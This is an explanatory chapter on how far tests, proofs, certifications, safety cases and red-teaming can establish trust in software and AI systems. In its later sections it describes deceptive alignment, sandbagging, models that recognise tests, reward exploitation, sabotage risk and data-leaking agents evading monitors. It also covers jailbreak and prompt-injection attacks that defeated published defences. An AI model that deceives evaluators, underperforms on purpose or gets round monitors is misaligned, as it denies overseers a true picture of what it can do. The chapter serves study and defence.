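If attacks alone could not show that a system was secure, buyers needed another way to judge how much to trust it. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into seven classes. It distinguished features, such as passwords and logs, from assurance, the evidence that those features work. It required the basis for trusting a system to be documented clearly enough for an independent reviewer to examine.

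Class D was for systems that failed to qualify for anything higher. In C1, users could control who read their files, and in C2 the system also kept a record of what each person did. B1 added labels such as "Secret", with rules that users could not override. B2 required a formal model of those rules and a search for hidden ways to leak information, and B3 required a reference monitor small enough to analyse thoroughly. A1 required no new features, only better evidence than B3, including a formal specification of the design and mathematical arguments that it obeyed the model. The improved Multics earned a B2 in 1985.

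The Orange Book also set a minimum testing period, which rose from one month for the C classes to three months for A1. Its ratings applied to a product but did not approve it for use at any particular site. That distinction mattered for Multics because each organisation that installed it decided how to use the security features, as Van Vleck recalls in *B2 Security Evaluation*. Windows NT is a starker example because it earned its C2 rating in 1995 in a configuration with no network connection. The rating was therefore of limited help to buyers who wanted to use the system on a network.

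The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and similar European standards from the late 1990s. A vendor names the product and writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. A laboratory then checks those claims at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). The version below follows the text of the Common Criteria (2022). iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) lists a newer European edition with the same seven levels.

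| Level | Evidence it adds | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests of the finished product against its specification, and a search for publicly known flaws | No strength stated |
| EAL2 | Basic design information, and the developer's own test results, some of which the laboratory repeats | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, and checks on how the developer guards the product during development | Basic |
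| EAL4 | More design detail, and the source code or equivalent for the security functions | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A more precise, partly formal description of the design, and a structure that is easier to analyse | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security rules, and a simple, layered design | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and verification of the design | High |

Evaluators rate an attacker's strength by factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge that an attack would need. EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor is likely to find economical for an existing product. EAL7 requires such demanding formal analysis that it is practical only for products with a narrow security function, and a general-purpose AI model is far broader than that.

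### What a certificate leaves out

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked a security claim, not how ambitious the claim was. Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. The security target followed standard requirements written for a "non-hostile and well-managed" group of users and for protection against casual or accidental breaches. The next year, the Blaster worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate had not been false, but many customers used Windows 2000 on networks where hostile strangers could reach their computers.

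The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, and Ross Anderson warned that this arrangement encourages leniency. The vendor usually drafts the security target too, so it can leave out the functions and threats most likely to cause trouble.

Defenders of the scheme reply that a government body licenses each laboratory, reviews its work and issues the certificate itself. Charging the vendor also spares taxpayers the cost of evaluating commercial products. And the security target is normally public, so a careful buyer can see what the vendor left out.

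The reliability of a security evaluation depends on how well it is supervised. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson showed that someone with basic technical skills could collect card details and PINs from two widely used payment terminals that had passed the industry's approval process. That process accepted Common Criteria evaluations that the responsible government body had never certified, and outsiders could not obtain the evaluation reports. This case is stronger evidence against loose use of the word "evaluated" than against certificates that a government has reviewed, though few shopkeepers would have known the difference.

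One remedy is exact conformance, in which a government or a group of experts, rather than the vendor, writes the requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls. Each vendor's security target must then match those requirements without additions or omissions. The United States has largely moved to this approach. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) gives 31 December 2026 as the last date for starting exact-conformance evaluations under the previous edition of the Common Criteria. Exact conformance makes products comparable, but the vendor still pays the laboratory, and experts need time to agree on requirements for anything new.

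### From silence to deadlines

A certificate describes a product on one date, and people keep finding flaws afterwards. For a long time, a vendor that received a private report of a flaw could repair it or leave it, and customers would never know. Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that when tiger teams broke into a system, its managers rarely released the details, although secrecy did nothing to stop a sophisticated attacker. Karger and Schell withheld their own evaluation until the flaws it described had been repaired.

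The US government funded a coordination centre, CERT, in 1988, after a worm disabled a large part of the early internet. CERT passed reports of security flaws to vendors and said little in public until a fix was ready. It set no deadline, and some vendors took months or years. In 1993 frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which people published flaws in full, often with working attack programs. This practice, known as full disclosure, made delay embarrassing for vendors, but it also put customers at risk immediately because attackers could subscribe to the list.

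Publicly disclosing vulnerabilities made vendors repair them faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that, at any given moment, disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair. Their study measured only the speed of repair, and a quick repair may still arrive after attackers have used the published details.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw private and publishing it immediately. The finder tells the vendor privately and sets a date to publish the flaw, whether or not a repair is ready. CERT adopted a standard period of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled repair, and Microsoft complained that customers would suffer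 for the sake of a rule. Project Zero later added a short grace period for repairs that were nearly ready, but kept the deadline. Vendors would have little reason to hurry if they could get an extension whenever they asked.

### Bug bounties and safe harbours

A bug bounty is a reward that a vendor pays to outsiders who report flaws. Netscape offered one for its web browser in 1995, and bounties became common among large companies after 2010. Some critics who had been reporting flaws for free were now paid for it, and vendors found the bounties cheap. The Pentagon, which had once relied on tiger teams, ran its first public bounty in 2016. Outsiders reported 138 valid flaws in its websites for about $75,000 in rewards.

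An unclaimed bounty is also modest evidence of security. If a vendor offers $100,000 for a certain kind of flaw and plenty of skilled people know about the offer, finding one probably costs more than that. The inference fails if another buyer pays more. In 2015 the broker Zerodium, which sold flaws to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely, while Apple had no public bounty.

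Companies can use bug bounties to conceal security failures as well as to fix them. In 2016 Uber paid $100,000 through its bounty programme to two hackers who had taken data on 57 million people, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. The public learned of the breach a year later, and a jury convicted Uber's former security chief in 2022 of covering it up.

Researchers also risk prosecution or a lawsuit, as the academics who broke the MIFARE card discovered. Karger and Schell had dealt with this risk by stating in their contracts that they were buying computer time for security testing. The modern equivalent is a safe harbour, a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. This promise binds only the vendor, but in 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security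 researchers under the main computer crime law. The policy is easier to withdraw than a statute would be.

### Disclosure for AI systems

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that the means of reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. They make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form for flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that a company can reproduce a problem and judge how urgent it is.
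- Companies should run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, modelled on bug bounties, with safe harbours for the people who take part.
- Developers and others should build shared channels to pass each report to everyone it affects, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

Legal protection matters more in AI safety research than in much of software research. Someone who wants to test a program can often run a copy on their own computer, but the leading AI models run on their developers' computers, and a developer can close the account of anyone whose questions look dangerous. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' terms and account bans. If that is right, the companies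 could remove much of the obstacle themselves.

Developers have adopted the second proposal in part. OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023 but excluded jailbreaks, saying they are not separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. Retraining a model to refuse one request may indeed leave a reworded version working, so jailbreak reports need different handling, but they are still worth collecting. Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 in 2024 for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many dangerous topics, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for one that defeated its biology safeguards. Both companies chose who could take part. Google's AI bounty, launched in 2025, excluded jailbreaks.

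The programmes widened in 2026. In January HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. In March OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an AI agent, but continued to reserve general jailbreaks for private campaigns. The term "critical-severity" in Anthropic's statement about jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 also comes from software security, where vendors have long graded flaws by how much damage they could do.

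Outsiders need to know how much skilled effort a bounty attracted before they can count it as evidence, as with the two years of review that HAWK survived. A programme open to a few dozen people under non-disclosure agreements may help the company a great deal but give outsiders almost nothing to check.

Most progress on shared channels has been among the companies themselves. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Independent researchers are not part of that agreement, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may have to report it to each company separately, under that company's rules.

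## What theory says tests and proofs can establish

Mathematics partly determines how much anyone can conclude when skilled testers find no flaws. A tester can prove a program correct by trying every possible input, if there are few enough of them. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra knew this, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains, but he exaggerated for effect when he wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

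A function that takes one 32-bit number has about four billion possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all within an hour. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸, which would take some 10²² years to try at a billion a second. A language model has far more possible inputs. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Testers can only try a sample and infer what they can about the rest.

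### What a run of clean tests rules out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time. In this sense, n clean trials rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. This does not mean the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

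Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If people use the system a billion times a day, that rate still means about 1,000 failures daily. More modest claims need far fewer trials. A developer who says that a model gives usable answers to fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests needs to test about 3,000 such requests and get no usable answers. If one request gets a usable answer, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

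The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions may provide little more evidence than 30 trials. It also assumes that testers recognise failures, and that the system behaves the same way in trials as in use, which can be false if the system recognises that it is being tested.

### Software that must almost never fail

This kind of testing is impractical for confirming very low failure rates, such as aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ruling out a higher rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of testing on a thousand computers running day and night.

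Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 how slowly failure-free testing builds confidence in a program. Suppose every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, and the program has since run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s). A program with 1,000 failure-free hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need 99,000 failure-free hours to have a 99% chance of lasting another 1,000. Much greater confidence than this must rest on something other than the tests.

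Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar verdict the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs, but Butler and Finelli found that this still requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, so that if one version fails, another can compensate.

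The second shortcut depends on separately written versions of a program failing independently. If two such versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Testers could establish each version's own failure rate with 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. But Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can just assume independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested it in 1986 by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

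The same objection applies to layered AI safeguards. If refusal training misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and a classifier also misses 1 in 100, the two together miss 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. A request with a well-disguised purpose may get past both.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that where they can, merely following a development standard may lead them to miss chances to reduce the risk.

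### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound holds when people use a system much as the testers did, but not when attackers choose the inputs. Suppose that, of a trillion possible requests, a model mishandles 1,000 that share some unusual feature. Its failure rate is one in a billion, and three million random trials have only about a 0.3% chance of including even one of them. As with the trap door in Multics, an attacker who discovers the shared feature can trigger the failure every time.

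An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, that is about 63%. A developer could therefore run 3,000 trials without a failure, correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and still have a system that an attacker would probably get past in 1,000 attempts.

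The developer can try to make up for this with more testing. To keep the attacker's chance of success in k attempts below 1%, p must be less than about 0.01/k. By the 3/n rule, showing that takes about 300 clean trials for each of the k attempts, or about 300,000 trials if the attacker has 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts to get past a safeguard are rarely independent. If the safeguard always blocks a certain request, sending it 1,000 times gains the attacker nothing. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the chance that the next attempt will work. The only way to estimate that chance is to have skilled people attack the system, so a larger random sample would not help.

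### Capability tests give a floor

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model couldn't do it with the instructions, tools and number of attempts evaluators gave it. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, while a developer who says a model is too weak to be dangerous is claiming an upper bound.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Treating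 the first score as an upper limit would have underestimated the same model's performance by a factor of 20.

Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have elicited a model's best performance. Further training or new tools may raise its score, and a model that can do most parts of a task may get the missing part from material a user supplies. Even as a lower bound, a score is hard to generalize to other tasks. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions, but this doesn't establish how often it would succeed at real break-ins, which are not drawn from the same set.

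For misuse, an upper bound is possible in principle, because a developer only needs to know what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could ever do. Evaluators can find this out if they are better than any attacker at getting the model to do dangerous things. Developers can give evaluators advantages, such as a version without refusal training or the chance to train the model further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose these advantages if attackers gain them too. For example, someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can do everything the evaluators did.

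Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators could match a government with large resources. That seems right, but a claim limited to amateurs is still worth making, because failed attempts by a well-equipped team are evidence that amateurs would fail too.

The comparison with attackers is less useful if the worry is what a model might do on its own initiative. A model could have abilities that no human evaluator has managed to bring out, or it could deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging). Developers can train a model on examples of a task to reveal what it can do, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

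### Proof instead of sampling

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise statement in logic of what a program must do, and prove that the program satisfies it for every permitted input, not just a sample. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may allow wrong results. Suppose a function should return the larger of two positive whole numbers, and the specification requires a result at least as large as each of them. A function that adds the two numbers meets this specification but returns the wrong number. The specification also needs to require that the result be one of the two inputs.

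The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) small enough for the kind of complete examination that James Anderson's panel wanted in 1972. It has 8,700 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying it at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, finished proving that seL4 prevents programs from learning information without authorisation on AArch64, a widely used family of processors. The result depends on a published list of assumptions, including that the hardware behaves as documented.

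AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. It then proved that the programs would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, far more inputs than any fuzz test could try.

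The seL4 proofs took twenty person-years and show that one kernel does what its specification requires and keeps programs apart. The October proofs covered 123 libraries in a few weeks, but they show only that 239 particular entry points do not crash, misuse memory or fail the checks already written into the tests. They do not show that a library's output is correct in general, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass. They also assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. The proofs are still useful, because memory errors are among the flaws that attackers exploit most, and Claude found and patched real bugs during the work.

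Google has since used AI to prove a much richer set of properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the software behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. They proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on the proof, people have to trust about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of how the processor works.

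Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker does not protect against a mistake in the 26,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

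Even specialists often make specification mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. In some of these cases, the dispute is between two defensible readings of the same English sentence.

A verified program can also fail because of code that the proof left out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The overflow was in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needed to run.

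### Why "aligned" has no specification

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that you must specify a property before formal methods can verify it. An engineer can specify that at most one traffic light is ever green, because "green" is a definite state of the system. Nobody has written a comparable definition of "deceives the user" or "helps someone do harm". The same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, depending on the reader's intentions, which are not part of the program.

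Researchers have proved properties of neural networks whose inputs and outputs had a clear physical meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network would never output that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Distance, speed and heading are numbers, so the researchers could state that rule exactly. A language model is vastly larger, and even if proofs could handle its size, someone would still have to state exactly what rule to prove.

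Developers could instead define alignment as a high score from a second AI model that judges the first one's answers. A proof would then show that the first model always scores high, but developers would still need to check that the scores are right.

Formal methods are more useful for the software around a model. A developer can specify that an AI agent's process never writes outside one folder, and a proof of this would hold for any output from the model. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of the software for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They regard the fixes as real and valuable but say that such an exercise does not yet establish whether the code is correct.

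### Safety cases

No single test or proof covers a whole AI system, so a developer has to combine them. Engineers do this with a safety case, which Britain made compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator states a claim, argues for it by breaking it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

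Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent write code on its internal systems, and claims that the agent will not send customer records outside the company in the next six months. The company argues that records could leave only over the network or hidden in code the agent submits, and that it has blocked both routes. The details below are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
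|---|---|---|
| The agent can connect only to approved servers | A machine-checked proof about the software that controls its connections | An approved server might forward data elsewhere |
| A monitor catches records hidden in code | A red team hid records in 300 submissions, and the monitor flagged every one | The agent may be better at hiding records than the red team was |
| Staff act on the monitor's warnings | Logs from a one-month trial | Staff may stop reading carefully after months of false alarms |
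| There are no other routes | A review by two engineers | They may have missed one |

Even if the red team was as good as the agent, a miss rate of up to 1% is still plausible after 300 clean trials. At a 1% miss rate, an agent that tried ten times would have nearly a 10% chance of getting something out. The company could run more trials, shut the agent down after the first warning, or make a weaker claim. The safety case should answer every defeater in this way or record it as a remaining doubt.

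Several AI safety cases have followed this pattern. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The template breaks the claim down by type of attack and then by test task. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for an agent that might try to leak data, much like the example above. Their case depends on whether the red team draws out the model's full abilities and whether the controls work as well in use as in the trial. Later that year Anthropic published an argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4 sabotaging its work was very low, though not zero.

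Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises on which many AI safety cases rest. The first is that a model that fails to show an ability in tests cannot use it to do harm, but tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. The second is that evaluators will see weaker warning signs before a dangerous ability appears. The warning signs and the ability might instead appear together, for example if one improvement in training produces both, or both might appear between rounds of testing.

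A safety case can also merely confirm what its writers already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. So it makes sense for someone other than the author to look for the defeaters.

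### Does the security standard fit alignment?

Most of the reasoning so far comes from fields that deal with attackers or rare accidents. People disagree about whether it should also apply to alignment claims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute where Barnett and Thiergart worked and expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. In 2017 he argued that AI needs what security engineers call a security mindset, which he contrasted with ordinary paranoia, or imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. For example, an ordinarily paranoid designer guards the file of users' passwords, while a designer with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions, so that a thief who takes the file gains much less. The aim is to depend on as few assumptions as possible. He thought a powerful AI needs to be designed this way even if nobody attacks it, because its own search for ways to reach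 a goal will find any gap between what its designers asked for and what they meant.

Navaie reaches a similar position by considering evidence. An alignment claim asserts that something is absent, but a model may be hiding that very thing. Navaie writes that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model conceals its real aims during tests. This is true only in a limited sense, as an example with invented numbers shows.

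| Kind of model | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90% | 98% | 97.9% |
| Openly misaligned | 9% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Deceptively misaligned | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The pass is good news overall, because it nearly rules out the possibility that the model is openly misaligned. But it also slightly raises the probability that the model is deceptive, and repeating the same test won't lower that probability. To lower it, the testers need a test that a deceptive model is more likely to fail than an aligned one.

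In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the comparison between training a model and security, because nobody is looking for flaws in the training method. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, since attackers adapt. Pope argues that if a training method produces a model with acceptable values 99% of the time, it will keep doing so, because the training process does not change to defeat it.

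Pope accepts that users attack models after release, but does not think a model must withstand every attack to have good values. Any decent person might behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and we do not conclude that everyone is bad. It matters more whether a person or model tries to avoid such situations. Pope also grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argues that the goal is to avoid creating one, and that designing every method to withstand one is probably impossible.

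Training can cause harm even though, as Pope rightly says, it has no intentions. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and models have often learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task. Yudkowsky's worry about searches that find gaps is therefore partly justified even for training, although this doesn't show that the gaps will be catastrophic.

If 20 developers each trained a powerful model with a method that works 99% of the time, and their results were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 18%. It would also be impractical to show that the method works that often. By the 3/n rule, this would take about 300 trained models with no failures, as well as a reliable way to recognise a failure, and no company trains that many of its largest models to test a method.

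Much of the disagreement between Pope and Navaie arises because they address different questions. Pope is mainly concerned with how hard it is to produce an aligned model, and Navaie with how hard it is to show that a model is aligned. Alignment could turn out to be fairly easy to achieve and still be very hard to verify. There is little dispute that the security standard suits safeguard claims, since attackers exist and adapt. For alignment claims, it fits best when a model is capable enough to recognise a test and might be hiding misalignment.

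Pope also points out that when someone breaks a cipher, everyone can see the recovered key, whereas alignment researchers often cannot agree on whether a result shows a failure. Pope concludes that the ways security researchers form beliefs and identify experts may not carry over to alignment. But if researchers cannot agree on what a failure looks like, it is also harder to check a developer's claim that there have been none.

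## Red-teaming of AI safeguards

A broken safeguard is easier to recognise than a misaligned model, because someone has obtained help that the developer said they could not get. The most direct way to test a safeguard claim is to have people try to get that help. For years, image recognition researchers took the failure of weak attacks as a sign of strong defences.

### Defences that worked until attackers adapted

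In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an AI system misidentify it. Other researchers proposed many defences against these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, and reported that the usual attacks no longer worked. Most of those attacks relied on calculating how each pixel affected the system's answer. A defence could disrupt that calculation without making the system any harder to fool.

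In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on disrupting the calculations attackers use, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences whose designers had attempted such tests.

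Carlini and Tramèr later helped repeat the exercise on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against either a fixed list of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

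The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on examples of attacks, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, but the rate in the retest was 96%. Two other defences restate or mark the user's real instructions so that the model gives them more weight. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Three of the four filters failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON relies partly on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. It failed 76% of the time against a program that had no information about the check and 95% against one that had the design.

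Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counts as a success if any one of the hundreds of participants succeeds.

The researchers gave the attackers in the retest plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, access to each filter's confidence score. The retest therefore shows that the defences can be beaten, but not what resources a criminal would need to beat them. The researchers deliberately left that question aside, and they accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

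### Setting up an exercise

A red-team exercise should start from a threat model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) recommends simulating the kind of attacker who causes the concern. To simulate a novice, testers can reuse prompts from recorded sessions with real novices. If those prompts fail, that is evidence only about novices, and an expert's success in breaking the safeguard doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

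Testers may see only the model's replies, as an ordinary user does, or they may have its weights. The developer may also describe the safeguards to them, lend them a copy of the model without safeguards, or promise not to close their accounts. As in capability tests, a failure is more convincing when testers have such advantages, in this case a failure to break the safeguards. The advantages also make a success harder to interpret, since an ordinary user might not have managed it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so full access is realistic when testing one.

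The time available limits what testers can try. UK AISI described three levels of testing: automated tests that take a few days, one to two weeks of work that includes developing new attacks, and several weeks of full expert red-teaming. The institute planned to move to a slower level when a quicker one found something worrying. This saves a lot of effort, but if a quick test misses a problem, testers may never run the slower ones, an issue the institute listed as an open question.

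A red team's skill can greatly change the result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks they found for each model in July 2026.

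| Model | 1,000 random combinations | 500 combinations guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% of random combinations of techniques worked, compared with 46% when experts chose from the same techniques. A tester who tried only random combinations would therefore have underestimated how often a skilled attacker could succeed.

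Organisers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack and who judges it. The 75% threshold is one possible definition, and a stricter one would make safeguards look stronger. The judge is usually another AI model, because there are too many answers for people to read. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be unreliable, since text that fools a safeguard may also fool the judge. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

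### Anthropic's classifier trials

One of the best-documented trials tested a prototype that Anthropic built to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prototype, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses one classifier to screen users' questions and another to screen the model's answers as it writes them. The researchers wrote a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it.

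Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To earn the full $15,000 bounty, a participant needed a universal jailbreak, defined here as one method that got answers to all ten questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. From usage logs and surveys, the researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

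Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gave, none answered more than five.

One report at first seemed to succeed completely because a programming error let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged its answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers. That is reasonable if the claim is only about the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the error, which matters if the claim is about the product. The researchers also found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading, with answers that earned points but would have been much less useful than their scores suggested.

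The prototype was too strict for everyday use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 4.4% got through, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. But people had spent those thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their failure is only indirect evidence about the later version.

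For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

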